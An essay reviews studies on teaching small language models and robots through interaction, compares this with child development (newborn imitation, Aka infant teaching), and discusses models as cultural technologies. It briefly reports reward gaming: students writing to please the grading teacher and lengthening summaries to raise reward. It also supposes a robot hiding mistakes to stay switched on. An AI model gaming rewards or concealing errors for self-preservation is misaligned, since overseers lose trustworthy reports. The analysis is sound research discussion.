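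A student model that trained on 90 million words and then wrote 331,200 stories for a teacher to grade got better storytelling grades than one that trained on 500 million words without a teacher. Mayer Martins and colleagues therefore say that one million words of interactive learning improved storytelling as much as 410 million words of ordinary training. The million "words" seem to be the teacher's grades, three for each story. The 410 million words were repeats of the same 90 million, which presumably taught the model less than new text would have.

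As the researchers point out, the method uses computing power inefficiently. The student took 20 hours on one graphics processor to generate 20 million words. At the speed they report, ordinary training on 410 million words would take less than four hours. The teacher that gave the rewards also judged the final stories, so the student may partly have learned to write what that teacher rates highly. For the student that had received the most ordinary training, accuracy at keeping track of objects in a text rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, but most of the other standard test results barely changed.

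Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, used teacher models to train a student model in conversation. Asked what it liked to do in summer, the student replied "What's the matter?" and said how angry it was getting. In the first experiment, a teacher rewrote the student's replies, and training made the student prefer the rewritten versions to its own. A combined score for the coherence of its text was 0.496 with one training method and 0.459 with another, compared with 0.425 for a model without this training. In the second experiment, a different teacher gave replies at set levels of difficulty, rising from elementary to near-native English, and the score ended at 0.465.

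Salhan and colleagues concluded that preference feedback improved coherence from one turn to the next, while fixed demonstrations did little. Their results support this only weakly, because the second experiment's final score was slightly higher than that of one of the two methods in the first, and the teacher changed between experiments. They also attribute the second result to a lack of preference feedback, but their description of the method includes it in both experiments.

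Neither experiment really tested Vygotsky's idea, because the difficulty rose on a fixed schedule and nobody measured what the student could do with and without help. Starting with the hardest level gave the same average on the standard tests (30.73), but a lower score for how well the output held together (0.399). People who judged ten conversations found most of them grammatical, but not concise, appropriate or coherent. They didn't judge the original model, so their ratings can't show whether the teaching improved it.

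In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model only on conversations between children and carers, totalling 10 million words. They tested it on BLiMP, a standard grammar test made up of sentence pairs such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", which checks whether a model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The dialogue model got 56% right, where guessing gives 50%, while the BabyLM challenge organisers' interaction baseline got 72%. That baseline was trained on ten times as much text, but the dialogue model also did worse than other entries trained on 10 million words.

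It was better than the baseline at telling a child's real reply from a random one (64.3% compared with 58.1%). Training it to prefer real replies raised the score to 68.4%, while training it on replies written by Llama raised the score only to 64.9%. Reinforcement learning with four different rewards gave between 60.6% and 63.7%, slightly worse than no further training.

The title's conclusion about reinforcement learning is broader than results from these rewards can justify. Two of the rewards compared the student's reply with a single reply from Llama. If a mother asks what the child wants for lunch and Llama replies "pasta", a student that says "soup" gets a low reward for a good answer. The researchers also call the work a pilot study and did not search for the best training settings.

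Stöpler and colleagues rewarded a student model for being understood. The student summarised a passage, and its reward depended on how well a listener model could answer a question from the summary alone. When they trained a student almost from scratch, the reward didn't rise in any of four runs and the output turned into nonsense. A student that started from a fully trained model earned more reward, but mainly by writing longer summaries, which grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70%. When the researchers penalised length, it left out small words like "the". Its grammar didn't improve in either case.

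The researchers had checked beforehand that the listener did worse when they scrambled the word order, so the reward contained some information about grammar. But removing the small words hardly affected the listener's performance. If the listener understands "dog chase cat", the student has no reason to learn "the dog chases the cat". This is a weakness in the idea that children learn grammar in order to be understood, at least for the parts of grammar a listener can do without. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether the method could work at all, because it lasted only 240 training steps and the student's BLiMP score was close to chance from the start.

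### Weak rewards and narrow tests

When a taught model fails to improve, the teaching idea may be wrong, the reward may carry too little information, or the test may measure something else. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, designed an experiment that helps separate these explanations. They trained small models on carers' speech, then used rewards based on predictions of how real carers would respond to the models' output. They repeated each version with different random starts. The table gives the change in the chance that a sentence the model produced was grammatical, for models first trained on 10 million words.

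| Response that the reward favoured | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Carer reuses the child's sentence structure | +6.0 |
| Carer doesn't have to ask "what?" | +3.1 |
| Carer acknowledges the child ("okay") | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Carer responds warmly | −3.1 |
| Carer's reply stays close to the child's meaning | −6.1 |

None of these rewards reliably improved the models' scores on BLiMP or on a similar test with simpler words. A reward for grammar itself did, so the models could learn more and the tests could detect it. The problem is therefore more likely to be the carers' signals. However, the reward for grammar came from a model trained on sentences from those same tests, so its results are a generous upper limit on how much a reward could improve the scores.

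The gains in the models' own sentences are also hard to interpret. After training with the most successful reward, the samples include "he is a turtle" and "i am a monkey". A model can become more grammatical by sticking to sentences it is unlikely to get wrong, and Liu and colleagues accept that theirs may not have learned any new grammar.

The worst result in the table may come from the way the researchers turned replies into rewards. If a child says "he goed home" and her father answers "yes, he went home", his reply is very close in meaning to what she said, so the reward encourages "goed". The reward is a single number, so it leaves out the correction in his words. Turing made the same complaint about teaching by reward. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much a child, or a model that could use the words, would learn from such replies.

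The competition's 2026 tests also don't have the student talk to anyone. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), they cover grammar, world knowledge, further training on language tasks, reading times and the order in which children learn words. Padovani and colleagues' best model improved at recognising a child's real reply, but its BLiMP score didn't rise, so it would get no credit for that improvement.

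Feedback did little for students that had barely begun to learn the language, and this result seems to be about learning, not only about the rewards or tests. In the storytelling study, a student needed somewhere between 20 and 50 million words of ordinary training before the grades helped. Salhan and colleagues likewise found that models trained on fewer than 100 million words struggled to keep up a conversation with the teacher. For models like these, a teacher's feedback adds to ordinary training but doesn't replace it.

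These studies also provide almost no evidence about how much effort tutoring takes, because no person taught any of the models during training. A parent who spent ten seconds grading each of the 331,200 stories would need 920 hours.

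## Where the comparison with children breaks down

People use findings about children as ideas to try, as evidence that a mechanism works, and as forecasts of how an agent will behave, and each use needs different evidence. For example, the weak results of the BabyLM interaction track count against the expectation that small models would learn language from a teacher as children do, but they matter much less to a designer who only borrowed the idea of a talkative teacher to see what it would do.

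An idea such as the calculation behind rational imitation doesn't need support from psychology, because a designer can test it by comparing robots with and without it. At most, psychology helps the designer choose which ideas to try first.

A designer who skips that comparison because "children learn this way" is using the finding about children as evidence. The argument works only if the finding is real, the proposed mechanism produces it, and the robot resembles a child in whatever the mechanism depends on. If the chances of these are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the argument holds with a probability of only 0.2. The mechanism might still help the robot for some other reason, but the finding would not be grounds to expect that.

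Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, trace features of human causal reasoning to the human niche, meaning people's surroundings, goals and limits, and argue that a model in a similar niche will benefit from similar traits. A household robot and a child both live among people who act for reasons, so working out those people's intentions should help both. But people tend to consider only a few causes at a time, partly because their attention and working memory are limited, and a robot may not share those limits. Lange and Kording rely on argument and existing research, not a new experiment, so a matching niche is only a reason to test a trait early.

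Forecasts of an agent's behavior based on children's behavior need the most evidence. A finding about children may not hold for agents. For example, promised prizes reduce children's interest in drawing, but the simplest reinforcement learner would show no such effect. Young children whose mothers correct them mildly tend to follow the rules when their mothers are out. To support a forecast that mildly corrected robots would do the same, a designer would have to train some robots with mild correction and others with harsh correction, then test them when they have no sign that anyone is watching.

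### What the learner already knows

A robot that runs on a pretrained language model already has fluent language and a great deal of adult knowledge when its first lesson starts. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words and pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 27 trillion words, or at least 270,000 times the 100 million or fewer that most children encounter by age 12.

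A count of words leaves out everything a child sees and touches. A four-year-old who has been awake 12 hours a day has spent about 17,500 hours among objects and people, and no number of words replaces that experience. Still, the gap in words makes a child's progress a poor guide to how many lessons a pretrained robot will need.

Suppose the father wants the smallest block at the bottom, for a trick tower. His daughter has no expectation either way, so she gives this rule a probability of 0.5. The robot has read a lot about towers and gives it 0.05. If each correction is four times as likely under his rule as under the usual one, a single correction raises her estimate to 0.8 and the robot's only to 0.17. The robot needs three corrections to raise its estimate above 0.5. The same reading might have let it build an ordinary tower without a lesson.

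The best reply is that children don't start from nothing either, and that every learner lacks local knowledge. Sigaud and colleagues argue that agents will need skills specific to a region or social group, and can acquire these only through practical interaction. "Only" is too strong, since people write down some of their customs. But no text records where a particular family keeps its jars, so research on how children pick up such things from the people around them is still relevant.

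### Bodies and carers

A child's hand works like her father's, only smaller, but a robot has to translate his movements into its own. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem. Sigaud and colleagues point out that many methods of learning from demonstration avoid it by putting the expert's movements straight into the learner's memory, as if both had the same viewpoint and possible actions.

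Children and robots also have different needs. A tired or hungry child stops paying attention, so a sensible tutor keeps lessons short. A robot can fail a thousand times overnight without tiring, so advice about lesson length doesn't apply to it.

However, people built the robot's surroundings for human bodies and expectations. Lange and Kording argue that this makes humanlike biases doubly useful. A robot that expects a handle to be for pulling will usually be right, even if its gripper looks nothing like a hand. This argument applies to expectations about objects and tools, but not to tiredness.

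A child's dependence on carers is harder to reproduce in an AI agent. Burdett and colleagues explain that teaching takes the teacher's time and that learners who ask for it risk being misled, so people often keep it within close relationships. Before contact with Europeans, deep-sea fishermen in Hawaii shared the location of good fishing grounds only with close family. It is fairly safe for a small child to believe the adults at home, partly because they usually have a stake in how the child turns out. A robot's tutor may be a visitor with no such stake, or a stranger who wants something from its owner.

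A robot's owner gains by teaching it well, as a parent gains by teaching a child well. The robot also depends on its owner for electricity and repairs, but this gives it no reason to trust or please anyone unless its designer makes it care about staying switched on. That would be a bad way to make the robot more like a child, because the robot would also have a reason to hide its mistakes.

### Copies and owners

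If the father spends 20 minutes teaching the robot and its manufacturer copies the result to 10,000 others, the teaching time averages about an eighth of a second per robot. If he taught it something wrong, 10,000 households have the same problem. Child development offers little guidance on who should be allowed to teach every copy at once, because no parent has ever had that power. Copies also help attackers, who can try thousands of phrases on their own copy until one works, then use it on the father's robot.

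Robots can be reset, which gives engineers experimental options that psychologists don't have with children. An engineer can show each film in a gaze experiment to a fresh copy of the same robot, or remove one item from the teachability checklist and train the robot again. It is therefore hard to justify relying on child studies instead of testing the agent.

An agent that has spent years learning one family's habits is harder to replace, because a reset would erase what it learned. In that respect it becomes more like a child, although its owner can still keep a backup.

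The other difference is whom the teaching is for. A parent can judge a lesson by whether it is good for the child, while a developer judges it by what it does for a product, and may earn more if users keep coming back. Parents also have interests of their own, such as getting children to fetch things, and developers usually do better when their products are useful. But parents normally want a child to need less help and eventually leave, as part of what they want for the child. A designer has to justify an agent's independence by its effects on the people around the agent, so comparing the designer to a good parent can't settle how much independence to allow.

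### Newborn imitation

Some premises borrowed from psychology are doubtful even about children. To argue that children are social learners, Sigaud and colleagues write in their 2021 roadmap for teachable agents that newborns can imitate complex facial expressions such as happiness, sadness and surprise. The claim goes back to experiments that Meltzoff and Moore published in 1977, but the largest study to follow the same babies over time contradicted it in 2016.

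In *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (2016), Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues tested 106 babies at about one, three, six and nine weeks of age. At each age, the babies saw or heard eleven one-minute demonstrations. Nine were human actions, including sticking out the tongue, making a happy or sad face, and making an "mmm" sound. The other two were moving objects, a spoon poking through a tube and a box opening. If babies imitate, they should stick out their tongues more when they see someone do it than during any other demonstration.

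In the 64 babies whose data the researchers could use at every age, no gesture passed this test. The babies stuck out their tongues more at a tongue than at the objects, hand gestures or sounds, but not reliably more than at an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face. A smaller study's findings would have depended on which comparison it used. The one-week-olds seemed to imitate the tongue when the only comparison was an open mouth (p = .028), but not when it was a happy face. Across nine gestures and four ages, babies made a gesture more in response to the same gesture than to at least one of the alternatives in 14 of 36 cases, and more than to all of the alternatives in none.

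Beating all ten alternatives is a hard test. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the comparisons were independent, all ten would succeed only 11% of the time. They aren't independent, so the true figure is higher, but a few failed comparisons alone would prove little. It is more informative that, for sticking out the tongue, the failed comparisons were all with silent, moving faces. Perhaps lively faces make babies stick out their tongues, though Oostenbroek and colleagues note that the models who made sounds should then have had the same effect.

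Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, listed eleven flaws in the 2016 study's design that they say favoured a null result. They reanalysed the raw data and found that babies imitated tongue protrusion at all four ages. *Individual differences in neonatal “imitation” fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) calls that reanalysis statistically liberal. The 2020 study followed 71 of the babies to 18 months and found that, even with the more generous scoring, early tongue "imitation" did not predict later imitation with objects, joint attention or whether the children recognised themselves in a mirror.

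A meta-analysis, *Does Neonatal Imitation Exist?*, pooled 336 effect sizes from 33 samples and found a sizeable average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. None of the 13 methodological features it examined explained why results varied so much, but the researchers' affiliation did. Some laboratories may be doing something right that nobody has written down, or they may have had too much freedom in how they analysed their data.

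Age could partly explain the conflicting results. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* points out that most studies with null results tested babies after their first week, and Oostenbroek and colleagues' youngest group averaged 11 days old. Simsir, Engur and Yılmaz tested 50 newborns within three days of birth, with scorers who did not know which gesture each baby had seen, and found that the babies imitated tongue protrusion. However, they mainly compared tongue protrusion with mouth opening, and Oostenbroek and colleagues' youngest group also seemed to imitate in that comparison.

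Heyes (2016), in *Imitation*, concluded that people learn to imitate. On this view, babies connect the sight of a smile with the feeling of smiling because adults keep smiling back at them. Richmond, Parrett and colleagues (2026), in *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation*, tested the idea by giving four-month-olds a toy with a mirror for about 20 minutes a day. When these babies watched other babies' faces, activity in movement areas of their brains increased more than in babies whose mirror was covered, but they did not copy the faces more. The brain result is itself uncertain because the researchers had to fill in the starting measurement for 34 of the 52 babies. Richmond and colleagues describe the wider debate as open and say that ManyBabies plans a large replication.

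Newborns may copy someone sticking out their tongue, but there is little evidence that they copy happy or sad expressions, and Sigaud and colleagues should not have stated that as fact. The error doesn't undermine their checklist, because an agent can benefit from social signals whatever newborns do. It would matter more if an engineer gave a robot a built-in link between the faces it sees and its own movements on the grounds that babies have one. If Heyes is right, it would be better to let the robot learn this link while a person copies its movements.

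This claim spread in a common way. Psychologists dispute a result, a review mentions it as one of many, and an engineer then sees it as a ticked property on a checklist. The checklist should record how well established each finding is and whether the design depends on it.

### Teaching in a hunter-gatherer camp

Sigaud and colleagues want agents that ordinary people can teach as they would naturally teach a child. Most experiments on natural teaching come from Western laboratories, and anthropologists have long doubted that teaching looks the same elsewhere. Hewlett and Roulette (2016) review the dispute in *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*. Margaret Mead contrasted "learning cultures", in which learners take the initiative, with "teaching cultures" like those of the West, in which teachers decide what to pass on. David Lancy concluded from anthropological and historical accounts that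 even deliberate demonstration is rare and that most cultures have managed without much teaching. Barbara Rogoff described Mayan children who learn by watching, listening in and joining adults' work.

Hewlett and Roulette looked for teaching among the Aka, hunter-gatherers in the forests of central Africa. They filmed ten babies aged 12 to 14 months for about an hour each and counted every time someone changed their behaviour to help the baby learn a skill or piece of knowledge.

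| What the adult or older child did | Times per hour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Used cues such as pointing or eye contact to teach | 4.1 | How to dig for yams |
| Demonstrated | 3.0 | How to chop with a knife |
| Showed disapproval | 2.7 | Don't take too much food |
| Moved the baby's body | 1.7 | How to dance |
| Gave the baby a task | 1.4 | Carry a bowl to someone |
| Redirected the baby | 1.3 | Away from someone the baby had slapped |
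| Showed approval | 1.2 | Singing |
| Handed over a tool and watched | 0.9 | A machete |
| Explained in words | 0.6 | How to build a fire |

This is good evidence that people outside Western societies also teach babies. About 40% of the time, the babies imitated what someone had just used cues to teach them. Hewlett and Roulette also cite examples from villages in Fiji and a survey that found teaching to be common in hunter-gatherer societies.

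But the lessons look very little like Western ones. Nearly half of the episodes lasted less than three seconds. In one, a parent watched a baby cut food with a knife and adjusted the baby's arm without speaking. Nobody used infant-directed speech. The babies spent an average of 3.8 minutes of the hour being taught and more than nine practising.

The study is small, and a civil war prevented the researchers from returning to film more families. They filmed during relaxed hours in camp, when adults had time for babies. They checked their coding of natural pedagogy with György Gergely, one of the theory's two originators, so the coding is faithful to the theory but not independent of it. Two of the ten babies received no such teaching. The films record what adults do, so they can't be used to test the theory's claim that babies infer general rules from the cues.

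Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Lancy meant lessons that dedicated adults design around the pupil, while Hewlett and Roulette counted even a nudge to the elbow as teaching. People everywhere may give such nudges even if planned lessons are rare. The nudges also become rarer with age, and Hewlett and Roulette cite later work that found only two or three teaching episodes a day among older children. Burdett and colleagues suggest that teaching is probably universal if it includes subtler forms, such as letting a learner watch closely or creating a chance to practise. They also describe an experiment in which 35 children had a puzzle box for 150 minutes and were free to teach one another, but did so only 23 times.

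A robot that waits for eye contact and a cheerful explanation would miss most of what an Aka parent teaches. It would need to notice a hand on its arm, or treat being handed a tool as an invitation to practise while someone watches. Aka parents also use the word *mateya*, meaning advice or guidance, which implies that the child may choose whether to listen. How much weight an agent should give a tutor's suggestions therefore depends partly on the tutor's culture, and a designer who copies the balance from a Western classroom applies one culture's norm to every tutor.

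### Learners or libraries

Some researchers think the comparison with children fails at a more basic level. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, the developmental psychologist Gopnik and colleagues argue that large models are best understood as a way for people to use what other people have written, drawn and said. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. The paper groups language models with print, libraries and markets. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail. A model condenses a vast body of text in a similar way, and can also rearrange it.

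A child acts on the world, builds a new picture of it, revises the picture when the evidence changes and comes up with new goals. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do this, but they wrote in 2025 that existing systems were very far from it and that making large models larger would not help. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on their work, calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

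Their account explains well where a pretrained model's knowledge comes from, but it is much less convincing about what current systems do. Developers now train models on the results of the models' own actions. They also run them as agents that write a program, test it and try something else when it fails, which a library catalogue doesn't do. These agents still mostly work towards goals that people give them, so the contrast with children has held up better on inventing goals.

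The difference between the two views is testable in teaching. If a model responds to the father's correction only by finding a better match in what other people have written, the correction should help least with rules that nobody has written down. He could invent a rule for his own blocks, explain it once, and check a week later whether the robot applies it to a new set. If it does, it has learned something from him.

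Farrell and colleagues also warn that models tend to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare ones. Aka teaching methods, for example, have probably left very little text, because Aka parents hardly explain anything in words and, like several other hunter-gatherer groups, have no term for teaching. A model is therefore likely to learn what a normal lesson looks like from people who write about lessons, most of whom went to school.

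Researchers who favour developmental or socially situated AI draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same dependence on culture. Sigaud and colleagues follow Vygotsky, Bruner and Tomasello in suggesting that interaction with carers, tutors and peers may be necessary for sophisticated intelligence to emerge. They cite deaf children who had no access to a full sign language, and neglected children in Romanian orphanages, who had more difficulty with abstract thinking that combines ideas. Those cases show that children need other people, but not that machines do. Language models became fluent with no carer to talk to, by learning from text that carried the culture to them.

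A more modest version of the social view is easier to defend. Agents and people need concepts that they both understand, and an agent can check whether it understands what the father means by "tidy" only by tidying something and seeing how he reacts. Lange and Kording add that letting agents act helps them learn about causes, which observation alone often can't separate from coincidences. Students who spend the least time on their problem sets tend to get the best marks, but a struggling student shouldn't conclude that working less would help. A model may still learn about causes from text by reading about other people's experiments. Those experiments won't cover the father's kitchen, though, so the robot will have to try things there or ask him.
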